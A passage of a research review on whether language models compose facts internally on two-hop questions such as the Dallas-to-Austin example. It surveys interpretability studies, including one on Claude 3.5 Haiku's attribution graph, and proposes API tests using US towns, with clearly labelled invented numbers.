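Comparing towns within one state keeps the correct answer the same, which matters because models produce some capitals more easily than others. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) examined questions about 78 national capitals in models that compression had made less capable. A country's popularity had no effect once the researchers held the frequency of the capital's name constant. If the tester compared towns in Texas with towns in Vermont, any difference might come from how often people write "Austin" and "Montpelier".

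Next, the tester asks the model for each town's state and each state's capital, wording each question ten ways, and keeps only the towns for which the model usually gets both right. The tester then asks the combined question and requires the model to begin its answer with the capital.

The tester also leaves out towns whose names contain their state, such as Texas City and Iowa City. Brauer and colleagues avoided a related problem by leaving out places whose names match all or most of their capital's name, such as Oklahoma and Oklahoma City. Towns with misleading names are worth keeping in a separate group. Nevada City is in California, so a model that combines the two facts would answer Sacramento, while one that guesses from the name would answer Carson City.

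A model that just names the state's largest city would be right about Colorado, because Denver is both the largest city and the capital. States like Texas, California and Illinois are better tests because their capitals are not their largest cities. Asking for "the capital of the state containing the town", without naming a town, shows which capital the model gives by default. Towns near a border help to rule out that the model is relying on a loose sense of region. El Paso, for example, is much closer to Santa Fe than to Austin, so a model relying on region might answer Santa Fe.

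Here are three patterns the tester might find. The numbers are made up, and cover only towns that passed both single-fact checks:

| Correct answers (invented numbers) | Often near the capital | Seldom | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly composition | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Mainly association | 90% | 45% | 6% |
| A mixture | 94% | 72% | 55% |

On towns that have no recorded link to the capital, the model's accuracy drops only slightly with the composition pattern but falls to roughly the level of guessing among the capitals with the association pattern.

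The mixed pattern would be explained if composition works for 55% of towns in every group and a stored association supplies the answer for some of the rest. To reach 94%, associations would have to account for 39 of the remaining 45 percentage points, or 87% of the towns where composition fails. In the middle group, they would have to account for 17 of the 45 points, or 38%.

Even a perfect composition pattern wouldn't show how the model answers the original question, because it might still use a stored link from Dallas to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing Texas with California inside Claude while leaving Dallas in the prompt.

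### Rare towns and weak first facts

The main difficulty with the test is that towns rarely mentioned near their state capital tend to be rarely mentioned at all, so the model may be less likely to know which state they are in. Accuracy would then fall from the first group to the last even if the model always composed the facts.

Checking the single facts helps, but a town can pass with a weakly learned fact. Suppose a model always composes, and does better when it names a town's state correctly in all ten wordings than when it manages only seven to nine. These numbers are also made up:

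| Correct answers (invented numbers) | Often near the capital | Never near the capital |
|---|---|---|
| State right in all ten wordings | 92% | 88% |
| State right in seven to nine wordings | 62% | 58% |
| All towns together | 89% | 64% |

The totals differ by 25 points, mostly because the model learned the states of often-mentioned towns better. It firmly learned the state for 90% of those towns, but for only 20% of the never-mentioned ones. Among towns whose states it learned equally well, the difference is only four points. If the model relied on associations, a large difference would remain within each row.

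Comparing models of different sizes has the same problem. *LMEnt* reports that larger models were better at learning facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but that size had little effect on rarer facts. A larger model might therefore do better on Dallas and no better on Muleshoe simply because it knows more about places like Dallas.

A model can score equally well on two sets of single facts and still be worse at using one of them, as with the held-out people in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Failure on Muleshoe might have a similar cause, so it would be weak evidence that the model answers the Dallas question by association. But success on many towns like Muleshoe would be good evidence that the model can compose facts.

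One way around the problem is to use towns that are well known for reasons unrelated to their state's government. Roswell, New Mexico, is famous for stories about aliens, so a model has probably learned its state well but may link the town only weakly to Santa Fe. Another way is to fine-tune the model on facts about invented subjects, as Balesni and colleagues did, which gives every first fact the same amount of training.

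Changing the second relation is simpler still. If the tester keeps Dallas and asks for the state's bird, motto or place in the order of admission to the union, the first fact is equally strong in every question. The second facts will vary in strength, but the tester can measure this by asking about Texas directly. If the model knows all of these facts about Texas but can give only the capital when the question mentions Dallas, it is probably relying on a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

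### Wrong answers

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted the mistakes that LLaMA 2 7B made on two-hop questions when it knew both facts. In a sample of 200 questions from MQuAKE, they put the mistakes into four groups:

| Mistake | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the bridge entity | "France" when the question asks for the country's head of state | 36% |
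| Gives a wrong answer of the right kind, with no sign of the bridge | "Italy" as the nationality of the American singer Donna Summer | 15% |
| Gives something else connected with the bridge | "Los Angeles" as the capital of the country where a song originated | 14% |
| Links the subject directly to the answer | "Italy" as the home country of the Italian footballer Giorgio Chinaglia's sport | 12% |

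Chinaglia's sport is football, which originated in England. The model answered Italy, where Chinaglia came from, so it seems to have skipped the sport. A stored association between Chinaglia and Italy should produce this kind of mistake.

In the test with US towns, the most common mistake might also be to answer with the bridge entity. As with "Denmark" in the question about *Hamlet*, answering "Texas" would not prove that the model had started to combine the facts.

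"Houston" would be a more informative answer. A model that can name the capital of Texas is unlikely to answer "Houston" for a town more than 500 miles from that city unless it has internally identified Texas. If it also answers "Los Angeles" for distant towns in California and "Chicago" for distant towns in Illinois, it probably identifies the state and then gives the best-known city instead of the capital. The answer "Houston" would be much weaker evidence for Dallas, because texts often mention the two cities together. Li and colleagues interpret "Los Angeles" in their example as a sign that the model had identified the United States. But the logit lens showed the country only at the last layer, too late to have led to that answer, so the model may have linked the song directly to the city.

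If the model answered with another state's capital, that would show it had identified the kind of answer required. It could have placed the town in the wrong state or defaulted to a familiar capital. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* gives a reason to suspect the default. When the compressed models answered with a wrong national capital from the test set, that capital was more frequent in text than the correct one in 62–100% of cases, depending on the model. If most wrong answers in the US-town test were "Sacramento", whatever the state, a default guess would be the obvious explanation.

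Towns for which the model gets the state wrong are useful here, although the tester leaves them out of the main score. Suppose a model consistently places a Texan town in Ohio. If it composes the facts, it should give "Columbus" as the capital of the town's state. A stored link to the real capital would produce "Austin", and a default guess would produce the same capital for every town. If the model's wrong capitals matched its wrong states across many towns and states, that would be strong evidence that it uses the state it assigns to a town to find the capital. The towns should be far from the states in which the model places them, because a town just inside the Texas border might have real links to the neighbouring state's capital.

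## In open models, do right answers go with an internal intermediate step?

In open models, researchers can examine internal states to test whether a model finds the bridge entity more often when it answers a two-hop question correctly. Biran and colleagues did this for six models and detected the bridge entity nearly as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

### The bridge entity behind right and wrong answers

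They used Patchscopes, a method that makes a model describe one of its own vectors in words. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they inserted the vector from "Imagine" at the end of another prompt that lists entities such as Syria and Samsung with short descriptions. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector contained the bridge entity in some form. In early layers, Patchscopes can reveal entities that aren't among the logit lens's top words.

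The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from an incomplete version of the question. They then compared the questions it answered correctly with those it missed even though it could recall both facts. Each set contained between 172 and 656 questions, depending on the model.

| Model | Bridge readable at the subject, right answers | Bridge readable at the subject, wrong answers | Average layer, right | Average layer, wrong |
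|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Suppose someone guessed that a model had answered correctly whenever the bridge entity was readable. On an equal mix of right and wrong answers, this guess would be correct about 58% of the time for LLaMA 2 7B, where the difference is largest. The figure would be 50% for LLaMA 3 8B, which is no better than chance, and slightly lower for Pythia 6.9B.

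Patchscopes' errors may hide part of the difference. When a model answers correctly, its state at the last position must contain the answer, but Patchscopes found the answer there in only 71–86% of these cases. It probably misses some bridge entities too. It could also find a bridge entity that the original run never produced. The model keeps processing the inserted vector, so it might look up the singer of "Imagine" while describing the song.

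### Second lookups that come too late

Biran and colleagues suspected that models often fail because they find the bridge entity too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. The average layers in the table support this only weakly. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared three layers later for wrong answers than for right ones. The delay was about two layers or less in three other models, and in the remaining two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

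They also looked for the layer where information moves from the subject to the last position. In one test, they blocked the last position from attending to the subject, seven layers at a time, to see when this changed the output. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable at about layer 9, information reached the last position at about layer 10, and the answer appeared at about layer 13. When it answered wrongly, information moved at about layer 7, before the bridge entity was readable at about layer 12. In those cases, the model may have passed on information about the subject before it finished the first lookup.

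That comparison is weakened by its use of different criteria for the two sets. For right answers, blocking attention had to make the model wrong, whereas for wrong answers any change in the text counted. The looser criterion could pick up earlier effects unrelated to the bridge entity.

The researchers tested their explanation more directly with "back-patching". Suppose the vector at the last position represents John Lennon by layer 20, but the layers that could identify his spouse are around layer 10. They would copy the vector from layer 20 into layer 10, at the same position in the same prompt. The model would then process the vector through layers 10 to 20 again and could use the facts stored there.

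Biran and colleagues tried this with every combination of a later source layer and an earlier target layer. At least one combination produced the right answer for 32–66% of the missed questions when they moved the vector at the subject, and for 36–62% when they moved the one at the last position. In LLaMA 2 13B, moving the vector at the last position worked best from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the second lookup had come too late. At the subject, the best source layers were low, which suggests that the first lookup had also needed more processing.

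These rates show how many failures at least one rerun can repair, not how many have this cause. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations to try for each position, and the experimenter doesn't know in advance which will work. With so many attempts, disturbing the computation might sometimes produce a common answer, such as a country, by chance. Patchscopes also found the right answer at the last position in 33–65% of the questions that the models got wrong, so in some cases the second lookup may have succeeded before the model settled on a different word.

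Still, back-patching adds no facts and changes no weights, so the model already had the knowledge it needed to answer the repaired questions. A wrong answer to a two-hop question is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot combine the facts.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model does two lookups in sequence, the bridge entity should appear before the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes on questions from MQuAKE that GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. These are the average layers at which each entity first became readable:

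| Model and number of hops | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J 6B, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J 6B, three hops | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer in both models, as expected. On three-hop questions, Llama's answer becomes readable after the first bridge entity but before the second, which becomes readable at the subject only at about layer 7.4. On four-hop questions, Llama's answer comes before the first bridge too. GPT-J's four-hop average keeps the expected order, but it comes from only 42 questions. Counting individual questions, Liu and colleagues found that reversals became more common with more hops.

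Even with two hops, the order in which the bridge entity and the answer appear depends on the token position being read. At the last position, Llama's answer appears at about layer 10 and the bridge entity at about layer 12. Biran and colleagues' averages show the same order at that position in three of their four LLaMA models. The models could still compute the bridge entity before the answer, because it is readable earlier at the subject, and attention could carry it to the last position in a form that Patchscopes doesn't reveal.

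In a different account, which Liu and colleagues call recall-and-extract, the early layers recall many related facts at once, and attention in later layers selects what fits the question. In the Dallas prompt, "the capital of the state" might already make capital cities more available, and "Dallas" might bring up Texas, Austin and Houston together. The model would then most likely reach the answer through Texas, but it wouldn't need to settle on Texas before Austin became available.

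To test whether the early traces of the answer matter, they added noise to the subject and recorded the resulting internal activity. They then inserted this activity, one layer and position at a time, into an undisturbed run and measured

effect = p(correct answer, undisturbed) − p(correct answer, after insertion).

In GPT-J, early activity at the last few positions affected the answer more than activity at the subject did, and its effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, it affected the answer much less than activity at the subject did. An early trace of the answer may therefore influence a weaker model's choice but have little effect on a stronger model's.

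Sequential lookups are still a good description of what usually happens on two-hop questions, at least in these models. But the reversals on longer questions show that a model can have an answer available before it has worked through the steps a person would use. Liu and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis, and they didn't test models larger than 8 billion parameters.

### States and capitals in Gemma 2 2B

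Researchers have released transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, so anyone can make an attribution graph for it like the one Anthropic made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But sorting the features of one graph into groups can take a person one or two hours, which makes it hard to study many prompts.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature from text that activated it and then sort the descriptions into groups. They used 100 prompts of the Dallas type, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with another country. GPT-5 mini found a group for the bridge entity in 97 of them. A human check of the other three showed that it had missed the relevant features in two graphs and that the third had none.

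GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt and Gemma's most likely next words, which might have led it to label a group "Texas" even if the group did not represent Texas. The researchers therefore changed the groups' activity. Switching a group off lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling its activity raised it. Both effects occurred whether or not Gemma answered the prompt correctly. For some prompts, the group may do more than represent the bridge entity. For example, the capital of the country containing Cancun is Mexico City, so features for Mexico could also help produce the first word of the answer.

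Since nearly every graph contained features for the bridge entity, their presence can't explain why Gemma got some capitals right and others wrong. The difference could come from how strongly those features were active, the second lookup, or competition from other cities.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used the same model but a different set of transcoders. They checked how each feature activated on several short prompts about the concepts in a question, then grouped features by the words that activated them. On the Dallas prompt, this put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin" and "say Austin".

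They tested the groups by trying to make Gemma answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states. For each question, they suppressed features for the original city, state or capital and activated the corresponding features from the Dallas graph. They compared their groups with a published set that people had labelled by hand, and with two controls:

| Features activated from the Dallas graph | Questions on which Gemma answered "Austin" |
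|---|---|
| Automatically labelled groups | 40 of 49 |
| Groups labelled by people | 38 of 49 |
| The most influential features, whatever their meaning | 6 of 49 |
| Random features, matched in number and layer | 0 of 49 |

The controls show that the result depends on what the features represent, and not only on injecting many influential ones. The random features hardly ever produced the intended new answer, although they suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did in three of the four kinds of question that Birardi and Paulo studied.

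Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the swaps produced the intended capital 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. The method did about as well on questions about book authors (78%), but less well on company founders (42%) and painters' first names (19%).

For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched for a suitable strength, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. Many attempts activated features for the new capital, which can produce "Austin" without any lookup from Texas. The 72.8% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often Gemma answers by composition. The swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku tested the second hop better because it changed only the state.

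Swaps seldom worked when the intended state was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. Birardi and Paulo suspect that Gemma gives these states' capitals a low probability to begin with, so a swap could fail even if Gemma has a usable representation of the state.

### Neurons that change "Scar" to "Simba"

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, three small models often gave the bridge entity instead of the answer. The paper also examined what happened inside those models on questions they had answered correctly. One such question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The bridge entity is Simba and the answer is Scar.

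For each question, the study selected 12 neurons at the last position and replaced their activity with the activity they had on the first-hop question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B then each began their answers with the bridge entity on 9 of 11 questions, and Gemma-3-1B did so on 8 of 10. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

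A small internal change can therefore turn a right answer into a mistake that these models often make on their own. But this doesn't show that the model had used Simba to reach Scar, because the copied activity came from a question whose answer is "Simba" and could have promoted that word directly. Part of the effect was also disruption, since copying activity from an unrelated two-hop question typically removed 85–92% of the right answer's lead over the bridge entity.

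To find out whether the 12 neurons formed a unique circuit, the study tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of them. Between one and eight neurons were enough to make the model prefer the bridge entity, depending on the question and the model. In Qwen, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do this for 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group had worked. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

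A group of neurons that changes the answer may not be the only one that can, even among 12 candidates. Alternative groups were more common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, though the cutoff for a slight preference was chosen after some of the results had been seen. The same neurons had similar effects on rewordings of a question but much weaker effects on other questions, so they don't seem to be general machinery for a second lookup. However, the study covered only the last position and could have missed such machinery elsewhere.

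Another experiment in the study shows that a causal test can misleadingly suggest that neurons contain information about the country in a question. In Qwen3-0.6B, switching off 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about national capitals, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other countries left the answers unchanged. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and the study found no evidence that this signal depended on the country.

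### Passing on a bridge or a finished answer

An internal state that depends on the question may still contain the final answer rather than the bridge entity. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) designed a test for this. They use "workspace" to mean the shared channel through which parts of a network exchange information, and they wanted to know what the receiving part does with that information.

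In their example, one part of a network represents who holds each object and another represents where each person is. Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The network has to output the football's location. The researchers replace the signal passed between the two parts with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

If the receiving part does not use the new message, the network outputs "room". If the message contains a finished answer and the receiving part passes it on, the network outputs "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the receiving part retrieves his location from the original story, the network outputs "hospital". Only the last case combines a fact from each part.

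He and Wu trained two small networks that differed only in their training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 new questions correctly, and both failed when the researchers cut the connection. An ordinary swap, which didn't separate the last two possibilities, gave the same result for both. But in the three-answer test, one network passed on the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the facts in all 512. Either mechanism can therefore produce both right answers and a successful intervention.

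They also trained networks with a second route between the two parts. Shutting down the workspace in two such networks reduced the number of correct answers, out of 512, by only 22 in one and 6 in the other. Yet replacing the message changed 76 answers in the first and 134 in the second to the one that combination predicts, so a network can use a route even when it could answer almost as accurately without it.

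Most of these results come from purpose-built networks with a few million parameters, which were given the facts in the input. He and Wu also tested an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to look up a name in a table of codes. Replacing the model's internal representation of the name raised the number of answers matching what combination predicts from 12 to 71 out of 128. But the model had already written the name, and the table was in the prompt, so this wasn't latent composition from memory.

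The design would work for the Dallas question too. When both prompts ask for a capital, moving an internal state from the Oakland prompt to the Dallas prompt can't show whether that state represents California or the finished answer, because both predict "Sacramento". The Dallas prompt could instead ask for the state bird, while the inserted state still comes from a prompt that asks for the capital of Oakland's state. The model should then answer "mockingbird" if the inserted state has no effect, "Sacramento" if it carries a finished answer, and "California quail" if it represents California and the model uses it to look up the bird.

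### Right and wrong answers, with and without the bridge

If models compose facts, their right answers should come with a readable bridge entity. This was true of 46–75% of the right answers in the six models Biran and colleagues tested. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the bridge features made the right capital less likely, so the bridge entity was more than a by-product of reading the city's name in that model. Neither result shows how many of these answers the models would have missed without the bridge entity.

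In the other 25–54% of right answers, Patchscopes didn't find the bridge entity at the subject. In some of these cases, it must have missed a bridge entity that was there. For LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes found 71% of the answers that the model went on to give, and 49% of the bridge entities. If it misses both kinds of entity equally often, the bridge entity was present in about 69% of cases (0.49/0.71) and absent in roughly 30%.

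Shortcuts could account for many of those, especially because Biran and colleagues didn't require the model to know the second fact for an answer to be included in the set of right answers. A model that names Yoko Ono but can't say who John Lennon's spouse was has probably not combined the two facts. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers had removed the models' knowledge of the first fact.

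The bridge entity was also readable in 41–78% of the cases that Biran and colleagues' models answered wrongly. Back-patching suggests that in some of these cases the model had the bridge entity but too few layers left to use it. Another possible cause is competition between the bridge entity and the final answer in the later layers. If the bridge entity is stronger, the model answers "Texas" when asked for the capital. In the failures that Liu and colleagues examined, the final answer was often no easier to read at the last position than the bridge entity, even in the late layers.

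The remaining wrong answers, 22–59% of the total, had no readable bridge entity. In these cases the first lookup may have failed, even though the model could do it when asked the single question. Liu and colleagues found that an entity a model can recall for a short question may be much harder to read from its internal state during a longer one. The first bridge entity was also seldom readable when the model couldn't answer one of the single questions, as one would expect.

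A model's answers agree with its internal states more closely across question types, as in SOCRATES, than on individual questions. A high success rate on many questions of one type is therefore better evidence that the model forms the bridge entity than a single right answer is.

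## How far can API tests confirm or weaken the claim about Claude?

Questions sent through an API can provide good evidence that a Claude model combines a town's state with that state's capital, but they can't show how much "Texas" contributed to a particular answer of "Austin". No one seems to have published a black-box test of the Dallas claim. Outsiders can no longer run one on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has retired it, though they can still test its successors.

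### Evidence for each part of the claim

The claim has three parts: Claude represents Texas when it reads the Dallas prompt, this representation affects the answer, and the path through Texas is the main route.

Asking Claude which state contains Dallas does little to test whether it represents Texas when answering the two-hop prompt. A correct reply shows that Claude knows the fact, but not that it recalls the fact while answering a question about something else. The test with US towns gives better evidence when Claude names the correct capitals for obscure towns. If it answers "Austin" for Muleshoe and dozens of towns like it, and "Sacramento" for their Californian equivalents, something inside the model must separate Texan towns from the others. Claude knows Dallas far better than Muleshoe, so the same thing very likely happens for Dallas.

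The answers don't show whether that "something" is a representation of Texas or a looser cluster of Texan things. Lindsey and colleagues could be more specific because they had examined the text that activates each feature.

Shared mistakes can help show that the representation affects the answer. Suppose Claude wrongly says that Texas joined the union in 1846, a year late. If it gives the same year for "the state containing Dallas" and "the state containing Muleshoe", all three answers probably draw on the same stored fact about Texas. Separate links from each place to a year would be unlikely to contain the same error. A tester would need many such cases, because a single mistake might be common in the training text.

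Testing whether Texas is the main route is much harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers "Austin" 2% of the time when the question names no town, 90% of the time for Muleshoe and 99% of the time for Dallas. Separate influences on a word roughly add up when measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The three percentages convert to log-odds of −3.9, 2.2 and 4.6, so naming Muleshoe adds 6.1 and naming Dallas adds 8.5. If the whole increase for Muleshoe comes from Texas, and Dallas activates Texas exactly as strongly, then composition accounts for 6.1/8.5 = 72% of the increase for Dallas.

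But 72% is too low if Dallas activates Texas more strongly than Muleshoe does, and too high if the model relies less on Texas when it has a direct link to the capital. The tester can't find out which is true by asking more questions.

### How strongly a good score counts

A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model relying only on association would answer 30% of questions about obscure towns correctly, through guesses and hints about the region. A model that composes the facts would get 90% right, and so would a model that uses both routes, provided composition works just as well when the stored link is missing. The tester asks about ten towns, and the model gets nine right.

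Each right answer is three times as likely under composition as under association alone (0.9/0.3). The wrong answer is one-seventh as likely (0.1/0.7). Together, the ten answers favour composition over association by a factor of

3⁹ × 1/7 ≈ 2,800.

If the tester initially considered all three explanations equally likely, the probability of association alone would fall from 33% to about 0.02%, while composition alone and the mixture would each rise to almost 50%. Because those two explanations predicted the same score, the tester couldn't use this result to tell them apart, even if it were repeated on a thousand more towns.

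The factor of 2,800 depends heavily on the assumption that association would get only 30% right. If regional hints and default guesses could get 70% right, the factor would be

(0.9/0.7)⁹ × (0.1/0.3) ≈ 3.

How well a model could do without composing is therefore worth testing, for example by asking about border towns and by checking which capital the model gives when the question names no town. The calculation also assumes that the ten answers are independent. If all ten towns were in Texas, a model could get every answer right just by habitually answering "Austin".

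### Low scores on other tests

Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate steps "in its head". Yet the same model scored very low on two-hop questions whose intermediate answer is a number, such as the one about Tesla's age at death. These findings can both be true.

The graph covers only one prompt, so a low average score over many questions would not contradict it. Even if Claude composed facts on only five questions in a hundred, the Dallas question could be one of them, especially since the researchers chose their published examples from prompts on which their method had worked.

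There are also reasons to expect Claude to do better with Texas than with a number. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best models combined facts far more often when a country linked them than when a year did, and Texas is more like a country. The low score also includes questions where 3.5 Haiku may not have known one of the facts, but it surely knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital.

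The low score casts more doubt on the word "routinely" than on the Dallas graph. But Lindsey and colleagues were describing a wide variety of tasks, including planning rhymes in poems, so a test of recalled facts covers only part of their claim.

The failures on invented facts are even weaker evidence against the graph. Balesni and colleagues did not teach those facts to Claude, and the failures could refute the Dallas graph only if their cause also affected the Dallas question. That is doubtful, because Texas appears in far more facts than an invented bridge entity such as Hay.

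Llama combined an invented fact with a real one, which makes composition in Claude more plausible. But this isn't evidence about the Dallas prompt, so it doesn't confirm the graph either.

### A failure that would weaken the claim

Suppose a Claude model gave the right state capital for famous cities but for only three of ten obscure towns, although it could reliably name each town's state and each state's capital. Using the same invented predictions of 90% accuracy under composition and 30% under association alone, this result would be about 30,000 times more likely under association. It would suggest that identifying a town as Texan is usually not enough for the model to produce "Austin".

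The California swap would then need another explanation. The California features might promote "Sacramento" directly when researchers activate them strongly, but have little effect at the levels that an ordinary town's name produces. Or Claude might compose for Dallas, whose name activates Texas strongly, but not for towns whose names activate it weakly. In that case the graph would be accurate for its one prompt but a poor guide to other questions.

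Failures with Dallas itself would be more damaging, because the link from Dallas to Texas would be equally strong in every question. If the model could name the state bird and motto of Texas but couldn't give either for "the state containing Dallas", its correct answer of "Austin" would look much more like a stored association. It would be hard to explain why a representation of Texas strong enough to produce the capital couldn't also produce the bird or motto.

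No API result could show that the California swap didn't happen. But a pattern like this would weaken the claim that Texas is the main route and make it risky to generalise from the graph.

### The case for questions and the case for interventions

Supporters of behavioural tests can point to a limitation that Lindsey and colleagues themselves describe. An attribution graph may predict that one feature influences another through a third when this indirect effect doesn't exist in the real model, a problem they call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". The path from Dallas to Austin is an indirect effect, with Texas as the intermediate feature.

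The experiments on Claude reduce this worry but don't remove it, because they set features to values that ordinary text may never produce. A question about Muleshoe runs the real model in its normal state, and a tester can ask about hundreds of other towns chosen by a sceptic. If the Dallas graph shows how Claude usually handles such questions, Claude should do well on towns that no one at Anthropic selected. If Claude does poorly, the mechanism in the graph is of little use for predicting what Claude will do, even if the mechanism is real.

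However, different mechanisms can produce identical answers, as in He and Wu's two small networks, which only an intervention could tell apart.

Replacing Dallas with Muleshoe also removes the stored link between Dallas and Austin, and a tester needs to know how strong that link is to identify the main route. Only someone who can change the model's internal representation of Texas can measure its effect with the link still in place.

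The case for using interventions to find which route produced a single answer is convincing. But answers alone can also provide evidence about mechanisms. Success on hundreds of towns that never appeared with their capitals in training rules out memorised links between those towns and their capitals.

The strongest argument for behavioural tests is that they can test how widely the mechanism applies, but Anthropic has since narrowed that advantage. Gurnee and colleagues swapped bridge entities in 50 two-hop questions on newer Claude models. Repeating an intervention over many questions provides evidence about both how a model reaches its answers and how often it does so that way. But outsiders can't repeat those swaps on Claude, so behavioural tests are still the only check on a Claude model that doesn't depend on Anthropic's own measurements.

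### What outsiders can still test

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.5 Haiku from its own API on 19 February 2026, and requests to it now fail. Amazon and Google also sold access to the model through their cloud services. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives 19 June 2026 as the end date on Amazon Bedrock, after which customers would need a private arrangement with Anthropic. Google's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives 5 July 2026 as the shutdown date on Google Cloud.

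Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models makes them unavailable to researchers who are comparing them. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, outsiders can study 3.5 Haiku only through saved replies, such as those from Balesni and colleagues' comparison of immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning.

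Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement, is the best substitute for a new test. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps included this model, so a tester could compare its answers with published internal evidence. It also allows more control over the reply than the newer Haiku 5.5, as Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* explains:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
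|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can query it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts a prefilled reply | – | Yes, with thinking off | No |
| Reasons before answering by default | – | No | Yes, when it judges this useful |

Prefilling matters here because the Dallas prompt is an unfinished sentence. On Haiku 4.5, a tester can start the model's reply with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and let the model continue. This is probably as close as an API user can get to the original experiment. The API has rejected prefilled replies since the Claude 4.6 models, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

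On Haiku 5.5, a tester could instead force the model to call a tool, a function the tester defines, with a single field for the capital. The reply then begins with the tool call and contains no thinking. But this format differs greatly from an unfinished sentence, and changing the format can alter scores considerably. Haiku 5.5 may also decline requests to write out its reasoning in the reply, which would complicate any comparison with chain of thought.

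The strongest models are even harder to test because thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although they may answer an easy question directly. A tester could keep only the replies without thinking, but these would come mostly from questions the model found easy, so the score would overstate how often the model can combine facts without reasoning first.

A tester would also like the probability of each possible answer. Anthropic offers a version of its API that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this version ignores requests for token probabilities and returns only one reply at a time. The tester can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly. If 180 of 200 replies are "Austin", the probability is about 90%, give or take 4 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish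 90% from 99%, but an answer with a probability of 0.1% would probably not appear in 200 replies.

It's no longer practical to teach the older Haiku models invented facts through fine-tuning. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, the predecessor of the model in the Dallas study, and described Bedrock as the only fully managed service that offered fine-tuning for Claude. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that AWS withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from most regions on 10 September 2026. AWS doesn't accept new fine-tuning jobs for models it has marked for retirement.

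Results on Haiku 4.5 would only partly apply to 3.5 Haiku. A high score would show that the later model can combine facts about towns and capitals, but 3.5 Haiku might have lacked that ability. A low score would make composition in 3.5 Haiku less likely without ruling it out, because a later model can be worse at this. Opus 4.5, for example, did worse than Opus 4.

Even a change in tokenization could matter. Haiku 5.5 divides the same text into about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5, so a town's name that is one token in the older model may be several in the newer one. The newer model would then have to combine those tokens before it could look up the state, leaving fewer layers for finding the capital.

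The most useful test would therefore run both kinds of experiment on Haiku 4.5. Outsiders could choose the towns and record the model's answers, and Anthropic could then swap its internal representations of the states on the same questions. If swaps worked for the towns that Haiku 4.5 got right and failed for those it got wrong, the two kinds of evidence would support each other much more directly than a score from one model and a graph from another. Anthropic promises to keep Haiku 4.5 available only until 15 October 2026, though it gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model.
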